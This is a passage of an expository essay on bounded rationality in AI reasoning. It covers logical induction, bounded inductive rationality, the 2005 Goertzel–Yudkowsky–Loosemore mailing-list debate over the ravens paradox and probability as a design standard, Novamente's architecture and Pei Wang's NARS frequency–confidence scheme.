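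These results concern the worst case. If the common belief about NP is right, every general method is too slow or too inaccurate on some networks. But those may be networks built to encode logic puzzles, and networks that describe diseases or the weather need not resemble them. Exact inference is fast if at most one path connects any two propositions and each depends directly on only a few others. Schwarz mentions other simplifications that designers use, such as looking only a few steps into the future.

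Hardness is also a poor reason to prefer a system that doesn't use probabilities. A rule-based program that could always tell whether the last proposition in Cooper's network was possible would have solved the same puzzle. It can be faster only if it makes mistakes or answers an easier question. A designer may have good reason to accept either compromise, but could also accept it in a probabilistic program.

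*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) scores a limited reasoner on its average performance over a whole class of questions, weighted by how often they come up. The best reasoner is the one that scores highest within a fixed limit on computation. Judging the reasoner by its worst case is unhelpful because, if it can't solve a type of problem exactly, the credence that does best in the worst case is 1/2 for every question of that type, however much it could learn from experience. Judging it by a single question is no more useful, because the best program for one question just has the right answer written into it. Under MacFie's approach, consistency is one possible means to a good average score, though somebody has to choose the class of questions and the weights.

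### Who can exploit the agent

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the 10^100th binary digit of π is a 1, and a bookmaker knows that it is. The bookmaker pays the agent $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1.00 if the digit is a 1. The agent is certain to lose $0.50 because the digit could not have been different, so this is a Dutch book by the usual definition. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the agent does not in order to do this. An agent would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every such bookmaker, and Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement implausibly strong.

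The bettor could do this only by knowing more or computing more than the agent. Somebody equally ignorant of the digit would be as likely to buy the losing ticket as the winning one. But if the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, a bettor who knows nothing about A can take its money just by comparing two prices. The agent seems to deserve blame for the second kind of loss, but it is much less clear that it deserves blame for the first. We don't call someone irrational for having a credence of 1/2 in heads and losing a bet to a person who has seen the coin.

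The one relevant difference between the coin and the digit is that the agent could in principle have computed the digit, whereas no amount of thinking would have told it how the coin landed. Whether it should have computed the digit depends on the prize and how much computation it takes. Nobody should try to compute the 10^100th digit of π for a dollar. But if someone has an hour and a calculator and can win £100 by finding the factors of 82,717, they make a mistake if they don't find them.

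The agent might try to avoid the problem by having no credence in the digit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in an April 1999 mailing-list discussion of reasoning under computational limits, when he suggested that the rational probabilities might be indeterminate in a case about an observer's position among infinitely many observers. Wei Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, asked whether this meant that rationality puts no constraint on the probability, so that a rational person could believe anything, or that the person should assign the value "indeterminate". In the second case, Dai wanted to know what the person should do when offered a bet.

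Dai's question applies equally to digits of π. An agent offered a ticket on the digit for $0.30 will either buy it or not, however it describes its uncertainty. It can refuse all such bets, but it will miss the ones that pay well, and many decisions are bets that nobody can refuse. For example, deciding whether to keep using a cipher means betting for or against an unproved mathematical claim. An agent with limited resources therefore needs some way of acting on unproved claims.

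Philosophers still disagree about whether to call such an agent irrational. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* discusses two recent papers on the subject. Jennifer Carr defends ideal standards, partly because she thinks any list of excusable limits is a matter of convention. People tend to excuse a poor memory but not a habit of using unreliable shortcuts, and she sees no principled way to draw that line. David Thorstad replies that what matters is the agent's cognitive architecture, the fixed facts about its abilities. His answer works better for machines than for people, since a designer usually knows a machine's memory and processing speed.

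*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* offers a compromise by requiring only what some computer program could do with unlimited time and memory. This restriction matters because some versions of the probability laws allow a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but one is certain to win. A theorem in the paper implies that no program can compute such credences. But the compromise does not help with Savage's problem. A program with unlimited time can compute any digit of π, so the agent would still have to be certain of the digit.

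### Logical induction

A more promising approach is to limit the bettors' computing power. If a bettor with modest computing power can keep taking an agent's money, the agent is missing something it could have noticed. But if doing so requires vastly more computing power than the agent has, the agent may be doing as well as it can. Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of credences in mathematical statements is built on this idea and works like a stock market.

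Each day, a slow and reliable process publishes a list of the theorems proved so far. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner also publishes its credences as prices for $1 tickets, called shares, on each sentence. As in de Finetti's game, it must buy or sell at those prices, and here the trade can be for any number of shares. The reasoner aims to set good prices well before the proofs arrive.

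A trader is a computer program that produces a new strategy each day for placing orders based on the history of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficient traders, whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and require that the size of each order change smoothly with the prices. Otherwise a trader could profit at any price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so the trader would buy it, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so the trader would sell it. If the trader's orders change smoothly, there must be some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

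A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader never has more than $5 at risk, because every share it buys after day 10 is certain to be worth $1. By day 110 it has paid $55 for shares worth $110, and its profit keeps growing without limit.

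The theory measures a trader's profit on a given day by valuing the trader's shares in every combination of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. This allows bets on statements that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of A and B is true, the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if neither statement is ever settled. MacFie considers only problems that some program can decide, because he thinks bets on anything else make no sense. Valuing whole portfolios this way at least partly answers that worry.

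A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and has finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*). The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that a computer program can meet this criterion. For any trader whose orders change smoothly with prices, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The program lists all the efficient traders, combines them into one trader that takes in more of them each day, and sets prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

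Much of what one would want from a good reasoner then follows, usually because a trader could exploit any reasoner that lacked it. The price of each sentence settles to a limit. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, since otherwise a trader could repeat the trades of an ordinary Dutch book every day.

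Even before its prices reach their limits, a logical inductor learns patterns faster than anyone can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and running it on the number n takes far longer than n days. The claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on a particular n is easy to write down but very slow to verify. The inductor's price for the nth claim on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If that price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and start again, never risking more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

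The theory also handles Savage's problem well. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, a logical inductor's price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The inductor learns to use the frequency of 7s because a trader could profit from any other price. It does not have to compute the digit or assume in advance that all digits are equally likely.

Logical induction gives some support to probability theory as a standard for agents with limited resources, because a reasoner that efficient traders can't exploit ends up with coherent credences. But the guarantees concern the long run. A finite number of days of bad prices can't give any trader an unlimited profit, so a logical inductor could set absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the criterion. A machine that runs for only a million days therefore gets no guarantee. According to *AI Research Considerations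 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the theory also provides no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task requires.

The program is far too slow to use. It has to simulate a growing number of traders and find prices for many sentences at once. To limit the traders' losses, it also has to consider the combinations of truth values not yet ruled out, and twenty undecided sentences can have more than a million. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the program uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about, and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A stricter definition of efficiency, such as allowing traders only time proportional to n², makes the reasoner faster but lets it miss more patterns.

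### Learning which choices pay

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study an agent that makes decisions, whereas a logical inductor only has credences. The agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, it can take either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The only guidance standard theory gives is to compute the digit and choose accordingly. Oesterheld et al. want a theory on which an agent that can't predict such digits should take the 0.6.

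Each time it chooses, the agent also estimates the reward it will get. It compares itself with a list of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for each choice. Oesterheld and colleagues impose two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it actually gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

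Suppose that each round offers a choice between a new, distant digit of π and a sure amount x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. This promise is always kept, so after some point the agent's estimates cannot be lower than x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Testing it earns 0.5 on average, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. Similar hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 raise this minimum to 0.5. The agent must therefore expect at least the larger of x and 0.5, and since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by almost always taking the sure amount when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5.

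The theory also covers cases in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and nothing if it chooses the box. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its choice in advance. But if it knew it would take the 0.5, the box would be worth more and it would take the box instead, and if it knew it would take the box, the box would be empty and it would take the 0.5. So no agent can both know its choice in advance and choose the better option. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because it always receives the reward predicted by the hypothesis that recommends the 0.5.

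Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a poor one eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating rewards for long.

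The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses on its list. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent can run within that limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent can't run within the same limit if its list contains every hypothesis that does. The standard therefore differs from bounded optimality, which compares a program with others that can run on the same machine.

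Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. The agent also considers only the reward from its present choice, not how that choice might affect later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem, so they settle for an agent that learns over many decisions.

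Their result still matters for Goertzel's question, because the agent avoids Dutch books without coherent credences. If one option in each round guarantees a reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. If an option's rewards are unpredictable but have a known average, the agent learns to earn at least that average. Neither condition is stated in terms of probabilities, and the auction doesn't calculate expected utilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger versions of the conditions could imply coherence.

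## Probability theory as a standard for judging a mind or as its working method

A designer can judge an agent by a standard that the agent doesn't use in its own calculations, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction. Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about the difference between a standard and a working method on the SL4 mailing list in September 2005. Yudkowsky thought that Goertzel's main complaint about probability theory came from overlooking this difference.

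### The exchange on SL4

On 13 September, Yudkowsky answered a message in which Goertzel had listed four jobs that an AI must do efficiently and that he thought probability theory gave little help with:

- attention allocation, or deciding which beliefs and tasks to spend time on
- credit assignment, or working out which earlier steps led to a success
- concept creation
- inference control, or learning which chains of reasoning to follow.

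A system with ten thousand beliefs, for example, could try to combine almost fifty million pairs of them. The laws of probability limit what it may conclude from any pair, but they don't specify which pair to try first. In the message that Yudkowsky quotes, Goertzel accepted that a system could do all four of these jobs consistently with probability theory, but only by adding many structures "that are not suggested by probability theory".

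Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was treating probability theory as a library of software routines. "Probability theory is not a fast algorithm for AI," he wrote. "It's your sanity check." In his view, a program should do the exact calculation if it has enough computing resources. Otherwise it should use another algorithm, and the designer should watch for results that the exact calculation could not give.

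He compared this to casting out nines, an old trick for checking arithmetic by adding up digits until only one is left. For 47 × 23, the two numbers reduce to 2 and 5. Their product is 10, which reduces to 1, and so does the right answer, 1,081. Somebody who got 1,091 would know it was wrong because it reduces to 2. The trick is quicker than the multiplication, but it doesn't give the answer, and it misses some errors, such as 1,801, which also reduces to 1.

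Yudkowsky also gives a real example, in which Michael Wilson sent him a complicated formula and asked if there was a more efficient way to compute it. Yudkowsky could tell that the formula contained an error without needing to know the right answer, because according to probability theory, nobody could get the end result from Wilson's premises. The error was that Wilson had divided by zero.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their messages suggests. Both expected a working AI to use approximations. Goertzel called probability theory a very useful branch of mathematics and said he had built much of Novamente on it. Yudkowsky objected to the claim that the theory itself was wrong. He wrote that he would not have complained if Goertzel had said that Novamente rounds a tiny amount of evidence down to zero to save computing power.

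A week earlier, Yudkowsky had explained the difference with an analogy, quoted in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005). He said that Bayesian inference and expected utility are for measuring the power of an intelligence, and that knowing how to measure a wing's lift is different from knowing how to build an aeroplane. The analogy suits expected utility better than coherence, because coherence is useful to the designer only if it helps the agent succeed.

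Goertzel's four jobs are also harder to check than Yudkowsky's examples. A decision to think about rain before thinking about lunch can't be compared with a correct probability, as a credence in rain can. The designer could in principle compare the expected utilities of different orders of thinking, but that raises Savage's problem again, because the comparison has to account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

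Yudkowsky partly agreed about concept creation. He had recommended the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook to Goertzel, but he recalled snorting when he read Jaynes's description of a reasoning "robot" that came with ready-made hypotheses. Bayes' rule moves credence between hypotheses an agent already has but does not produce new ones. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can learn how its internal symbols relate to the world, but nobody can run AIXI.

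Goertzel and Yudkowsky later described the confusion in similar terms. In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel said that a person could believe rationality is the right way to solve problems in principle without believing that using its tools explicitly works well in practice, or the reverse. Yudkowsky's later essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* describes a lasting misunderstanding in which one person states an ideal and the other hears a recipe to follow in every circumstance. He suspected that the opposite mistake also happens, when someone recommends a sometimes useful tool and the listener thinks they are proposing the one perfect algorithm.

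### Ravens and white shoes

The quarrel had started with a puzzle. *The Paradox of Confirmation* (2006) traces it to a 1937 paper by the philosopher Carl Hempel. It rests on two premises, as Fitelson and Hawthorne explain in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*:

- Something that is both F and G supports the claim that every F is G. For example, a black raven supports "all ravens are black".
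- Evidence that supports a claim also supports any logically equivalent claim.

"All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", since both are false exactly when some raven isn't black. A white shoe is a non-black non-raven, so it supports the second claim and therefore also the first. But it seems absurd that anyone could study ravens by looking at shoes.

Most Bayesians accept this conclusion and explain that the support is usually tiny. Goertzel disagreed, writing on 9 September that if probability theory "as standardly deployed" counts a non-black non-raven as any evidence, something is wrong with it. He added that an approach with small errors might still be valuable for practical AI.

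In Bayesian terms, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Whether a white shoe supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black depends on how the observer found the shoe. Someone who picks up something they already know is a shoe and then checks its colour normally learns nothing about ravens. But someone who picks at random from all the non-black things in the world might have picked a non-black raven, if there are any. Getting a shoe instead is slight evidence that there are none.

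The same approach shows that a black raven can count against the claim that all ravens are black. Fitelson and Hawthorne describe an example that the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1967. An observer knows that there are either 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds, or 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If all ravens are black, a random bird has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black raven. If one raven is white, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. So an observer who picks a bird at random and gets a black raven should become less confident that all ravens are black.

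### Goertzel's bag

Goertzel had withdrawn his original objection by 13 September, but the next day he posted a link to an essay with a new example, in which he seemed to avoid the paradox using only elementary probability. He asked readers to point out any mistake. Yudkowsky was about to go to bed, so he left the problem as an exercise for the list.

In the example, a bag contains two objects, each black or white, and at least one is a raven. An assistant takes a white object out of the bag at random, and it turns out not to be a raven. The remaining object must therefore be a raven, and the question is whether it is black or white. Let p be the prior probability that the bag held a black raven and a white non-raven, and q the prior probability that it held a white raven and a white non-raven.

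Goertzel crossed out the combinations that the observation had excluded and rescaled the other two so that they added up to 1:

P(black raven | observation) = p / (p + q)

P(white raven | observation) = q / (p + q)

The odds between the two are still p to q, so the observation seemed to reveal nothing about the raven's colour.

A little over an hour after Yudkowsky's message, Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that Goertzel had left out the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation under each possibility. If the raven is black, the non-raven is the only white object in the bag, so the assistant is certain to take it out. If the raven is white, there are two white objects, and the assistant takes out the non-raven only half the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, so the odds after the observation are

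(p × 1) / (q × 1/2) = 2p / q.

If the odds were even before the observation, they are now 2 to 1 that the raven is black, a probability of 2/3. The white non-raven is therefore evidence that every raven in the bag is black, which agrees with Hempel's conclusion.

Yudkowsky explained the mistake the next day without algebra. Goertzel had treated "a white raven and a white non-raven" as a single possibility, but it covers two equally likely ones, because the assistant might take out either object. The observation rules out the one in which the raven comes out, which removes half of the pair's probability. Yudkowsky compared this to asking a father of two whether he has a boy. If he says yes, the probability that the other child is a girl is 2/3. But if you meet one of the two children at random and it is a boy, the probability that the other is a girl is 1/2, because you are twice as likely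 to meet a boy if both children are boys as if only one is.

By then Goertzel had accepted the correction, using his wife's comparison to a two-headed coin and an ordinary one. His note matched heads to white objects and the tail to the black one. Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer, because the two-headed coin then represents the bag with two white objects and the odds favour a white raven. The comparison works if heads represents a non-raven, because when the raven is black, a request for a white object always produces a non-raven, just as the two-headed coin always lands heads.

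Goertzel's formula is correct for a slightly different draw. Suppose the assistant takes out one of the two objects at random, regardless of colour, and it is a white non-raven. The probability of this is 1/2 whether the raven is black or white, so the odds stay at p to q. The phrase "a white object that turned out not to be a raven" describes both draws, but only the original draw is evidence about the raven's colour.

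Goertzel had been trying to show that an observation could make it more likely that a non-black thing is a non-raven without changing the probability that a raven is black. Yudkowsky showed that this can happen, with two possible worlds of ten objects each:

| | Black ravens | White ravens | Non-black non-ravens | Share of ravens that are black | Share of non-black things that are non-ravens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
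| World A | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| World B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If a random non-black object turns out not to be a raven, this favours world A by 8/9 to 3/4, or 32 to 27. The observer should now expect a larger share of non-black things to be non-ravens, while the probability that a raven is black remains 1/2. Goertzel was therefore right that one of these quantities can change while the other does not. But this does not resolve Hempel's paradox, which is about two logically equivalent general claims. The two shares in the table are not equivalent, and both worlds contain ravens that are not black.

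### How far the check goes

The episode is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that designers should check their work against probability theory. Goertzel was building a probabilistic reasoning engine, and his formula looked reasonable enough to post. Comparing the formula with Bayes' rule exposed a mistake that he would have missed by asking whether the result seemed sensible, because the formula gave the answer he had expected. An AI that used the formula in this situation would have ignored useful evidence every time.

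It was easy to check, though, because the bag contained only two objects. Yudkowsky advised comparing the approximation line by line with the Bayesian derivation when a result is absurd. For a large system of connected beliefs, that derivation can require more computation than the system can perform. A designer can test a rule on small problems before trusting it on large ones, but some rules may work only on the small ones.

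A designer can find some errors in a program's reasoning without knowing the right answer. Yudkowsky mentioned that a final probability should not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. If a program gets the same evidence in two orders and gives different results, at least one is wrong. But a system with limited resources will often fail tests of this kind. In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel said that only a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could satisfy Cox's condition that different routes to the same conclusion must give the same estimate. The designer still has to decide which failures are worth the computing power to fix, and the tests don't show this.

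Yudkowsky claimed that probability theory also shows how much an agent loses by saving on computing power. Knowing that loss would settle the designer's question, but somebody has to calculate it, and it depends on the agent's goals and environment as well as the size of the error. LessWrong's *Law-thinking* recommends evaluating approximations by how well they match the ideal. This goes further than checking for errors, because it assumes that a closer match makes a better approximation.

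A surprising result can also come from a doubtful assumption rather than a miscalculation. After the exchange about the bag, Goertzel found a paper by Fitelson that he thought dealt with everything that bothered him about the usual Bayesian analyses. Yudkowsky replied that Fitelson's conclusions agreed with his own first answer, that one should state one's assumptions about sampling and priors because the results depend strongly on them.

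Philosophers still argue about those assumptions. Karmon (2026) objects that even if one white shoe provides negligible support for "all ravens are black", people see so many non-black non-ravens for every raven that the support adds up. Suppose an observer thinks that if not all ravens are black, about half of them are. On a logarithmic scale, a black raven then provides about 0.69 units of support, while all the non-black non-ravens the observer can expect to see for each black raven together provide about 0.5. Karmon concludes that a satisfactory solution has to deny that non-black non-ravens support the hypothesis at all. This is close to Goertzel's original intuition, but Karmon reaches it by calculating with probabilities, so the argument gives no reason to think that the laws of probability are wrong.

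### Loosemore's challenge

Loosemore doubted that a designer could learn much about a whole mind by checking its parts. In his 2005 post he drew on the study of complex systems, in which many simple parts interact to produce large-scale patterns that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Life, a game in which each cell on a grid turns on or off according to its neighbours. Some shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid. Loosemore did not believe that any formula could derive all of the game's regular shapes from its rules.

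Loosemore expected the same difficulty in AI. A designer who gives every part of a system a sound Bayesian rule still doesn't know how the whole system will behave when it has to learn from the real world. The system may work well for a while on knowledge its programmers have arranged neatly, then gradually stop working. Loosemore compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where any small patch looks fine but the whole floor can't fit together.

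Yudkowsky offered to take any three subtle features of intelligence and describe how an agent with infinite computing power would handle them using Bayesian methods. Loosemore replied that followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy could have made the same offer. With enough epicycles, or circles moving on circles, they could describe any path a planet might take, but planets don't move by epicycles. This is a strong argument that a mind doesn't necessarily calculate with probabilities just because a probabilistic model can describe what it does. It is less damaging to Yudkowsky's main position, because a standard for good reasoning, unlike an account of how planets move, doesn't have to describe the underlying mechanism and can apply to minds that work in many different ways.

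On the AGI list, Loosemore described in more detail a mind whose internal numbers nobody can interpret. Its concepts are active processes, each with a set of these numbers that governs how it interacts with other concepts. A concept's behavior also depends on which other concepts are in short-term memory at the time.

He again used ravens as his example. A person asked "Are all ravens black?" would usually say yes. But if a psychologist is asking, the person may suspect that the aim is to get them to think of strange exceptions, such as a genetic mutant or a raven covered in white paint. The numbers stored in the "raven" concept then matter less than who is asking. A defender of probability theory could fairly reply that the psychologist's presence is evidence about what the question means, and that a probabilistic model could include it. Still, the example shows that a system can't answer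 well just by looking up a stored probability for "all ravens are black".

Loosemore asked on what grounds anyone could reject the possibility that only messy systems like this can reach full intelligence, though he did not claim to know that it was true. If it is true, a designer who insists on numbers with a clear meaning will never build a fully intelligent system, even if probability theory is useful for judging the finished system.

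Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), which argues that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must contain at least one roughly Bayesian process. But such a process need not contain any number that can be read as a probability, so Loosemore could accept Yudkowsky's argument and keep his hypothesis. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* takes a similar middle position. It suggests that advanced agents probably form probabilistic models of the world, but that someone who examined a human brain or a neural network's circuits would probably not find explicit tables of probabilities.

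Large language models are a real example of this separation. In the main stage of training, developers score a model on the probabilities it gives for the next word, but they let the billions of numbers inside it take whatever values improve the score. So probability is the standard for judging the output, but nobody designed the internal numbers to be probabilities. The success of these models makes it more plausible that messy systems can be highly intelligent, but it doesn't show that cleaner ones can't be.

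### How Novamente divided the work

Goertzel replied to Loosemore that the human brain might work that way, but that it was neither the only possible cognitive system nor the ideal one. When Loosemore pressed him for reasons, he pointed to psychology and neuroscience. He thought that probability theory, with some added heuristics, was a reasonable model of how people reason about facts, and that evidence was growing for Bayesian inference in networks of simulated neurons. But he thought probability theory was a much worse model of how people learn movements, allocate attention, recognise patterns and create. These activities did not contradict probability theory, but the simplest mechanisms for them seemed to need many other tools.

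He had designed Novamente along the same lines:

| Job | Main method | Part played by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about facts | Probabilistic logic | The whole method |
| Learning procedures | Evolutionary search | Combined with the search |
| Recognising patterns in perception | Hierarchical pattern mining | Probabilistic reasoning as a fallback for unusual, hard cases |
| Allocating attention | Simulated economy | Results of probabilistic learning as data, where available |
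| Noticing patterns in its own activity | Statistical pattern mining | Statistics on the system's own behaviour |

Novamente used probability in both its reasoning and its search for procedures. According to a 2004 SL4 post about the design, the two could be joined through "the common language of probability theory". The search modeled what good candidate programs have in common and generated new candidates from the model.

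Novamente handled attention differently. Goertzel explains in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* that each item of knowledge had one set of values for how true it was and another for how important it was, with separate currencies for short-term and long-term importance. Suppose the system is playing fetch, a game its developers taught it in a simulated world. The belief that the ball is behind the wall is important during the game and unimportant an hour later, even if the system is just as sure of it. The laws of probability don't constrain these importance values, so a belief and its negation can both be very important at the same time.

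Loosemore answered that everything Goertzel had said was equally consistent with his hypothesis and with its opposite. In his view, cognitive scientists had used probability theory to model only a small part of people's reasoning about facts, mostly in hand-picked cases, and Goertzel was combining results from fields whose researchers did not talk to each other. Loosemore would not have been surprised to find Bayesian mechanisms in neurons, but he saw almost no evidence that probability played a significant role at the level of concepts. He thought that researchers who drew larger conclusions from work on neurons were relying on a view of concepts that decades of neurological case studies had contradicted.

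Loosemore was right that facts about which human abilities fit a probabilistic model can't rule out his hypothesis, because it covers every possible system. Only a fully intelligent system whose internal numbers have a clear meaning would rule it out, and Novamente was not one. Goertzel wrote in the same paper that its full architecture was still incomplete and that it couldn't handle even the social side of an Easter egg hunt. But Loosemore had no evidence for his hypothesis beyond his general argument from complex systems. Designers in the 2000s who had to choose between the two approaches had no proof that either was right.

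In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) reviews several decades of his work and still discusses logical reasoning, program learning and attention allocation as separate processes, which he hoped would help one another by sharing a way of representing knowledge.

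## Beliefs with two numbers instead of one

Loosemore suspected that nobody could interpret the numbers inside a truly intelligent mind. Pei Wang gave exact meanings to the numbers in his reasoning system, NARS, but he did not make them probabilities. Unlike Goertzel and Yudkowsky, he did not treat the Bayesian answer as the ideal. *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) presents NARS as a standard of good reasoning for agents that lack knowledge and resources, rather than as a quick approximation to the Bayesian answer. Wang thinks NARS is better only in the kind of environment he designed it for, where new evidence can arrive at any time and conflict with what the system already believes.

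Wang's main objection is that a single number leaves out how much evidence an agent has. Suppose one agent has tossed a coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads, and another has never seen the coin. Both may have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. If the coin then lands heads five times in a row, the first agent should barely change its credence, while the second should probably raise its own a good deal. Neither agent can tell from the 0.5 alone how much to change its credence. *The limitation of Bayesianism* (Wang, 2004) concludes that one probability value for each belief is not enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs.

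### Evidence that Bayes' rule cannot use

Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a conference paper from 1993, separates two kinds of condition behind a probability. An explicit condition is the B in P(A | B), a proposition that already has a place in the agent's probability distribution. The implicit condition is all the knowledge that went into choosing the distribution, such as statistics, rough estimates and general principles. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule can take in only explicit conditions, and these have to meet three requirements:

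- The evidence must be simply true or false. The agent can learn that it rained, but not that rain was about 70% likely.
- The distribution must already cover the evidence. If it covers "birds can fly" but nothing about a bird named Tweety, the agent cannot learn that Tweety is a bird that can't fly.
- The evidence must not have a probability of 0.

A designer who knew about Tweety beforehand could have chosen a different distribution. Wang thinks it reasonable to expect a system to learn later whatever its designer could have told it at the start, but Bayes' rule alone does not allow this.

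Jeffrey's rule, a well-known extension of Bayes' rule, removes the first requirement. If new evidence gives A a probability of m, the new probability of any other proposition x is

P(x | A) × m + P(x | not-A) × (1 − m).

But m replaces the old credence in A. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in rain, based on fifty similar days, and a visitor puts the chance at 0.6. If the agent uses 0.6 as m, the fifty days no longer affect its credence in rain. Wang calls this "updating". He wants the agent to combine the old evidence with the new, which he calls "revision".

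A Bayesian would treat the visitor's remark itself as the evidence. If the visitor says such things three times as often before dry days as before wet ones, the agent's odds on rain fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a credence of 0.75. Wang counts this method as updating too, which seems to be a mistake, since the new evidence multiplies the old odds rather than replacing them. But the agent has to know how often the visitor makes each remark in each kind of weather, and it needs similar knowledge about every other source it listens to.

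### Frequency and confidence

NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. Let w be the total amount of evidence about a statement and w+ the amount in its favour. The frequency f and the confidence c are

f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + k),

where k is a positive constant, usually 1. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence is 0 when there is no evidence and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. Wang reserves a confidence of exactly 1 for definitions and mathematics, which experience cannot overturn.

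After k more units of evidence, the system will have w + k units in all, and c is the share of that total it already has. Confidence therefore measures how stable the frequency is. If k is 1, the frequency will fall to w+ / (w + 1) if the next case is negative and rise to (w+ + 1) / (w + 1) if it is positive. The gap between these two values is 1 − c.

| Evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency after one more case |
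|---|---|---|---|
| 4 positive cases in 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 or 0.83 |
| 8 positive cases in 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.73 or 0.82 |
| Both together, 12 in 15 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 or 0.81 |

NARS pools two separate bodies of evidence by adding the amounts, as in the last row, even if their frequencies differ. In Wang's example, the system believes that crows are black based on nine black crows out of ten, then receives evidence from another source of three black crows out of four. Pooling gives twelve out of fourteen, a frequency of 0.86 and a confidence of 0.93. The result is closer to the first source because that source had more evidence. The order of the sources doesn't affect the result.

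The amounts of evidence need not be real counts. A user who enters a belief with a confidence of 0.9 is treating it as if it had nine clear cases for or against it. Evidence includes shared properties as well as shared examples. If black things absorb sunlight and crows do too, NARS counts this in favour of "crows are black things", so the frequency is not just the proportion of crows that are black.

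Conclusions that NARS reaches by generalising start with low confidence. In the 1993 paper, where k is 2, the user tells it with a confidence of 0.9 that doves are birds and that about 90% of doves fly. NARS infers that birds fly, with a frequency of 0.9 but a confidence of only 0.29. The same information about swans raises the confidence to 0.45. NARS then learns that penguins are birds and do not fly, and its belief that birds fly now has a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.55. A single penguin would falsify a universal law, but NARS keeps its belief with a lower frequency. The 0.6 is an average that gives the three kinds of bird equal weight, regardless of how many birds of each kind there are, so it is a poor guide to whether the next bird you see will fly.

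### Why NARS tolerates contradictions

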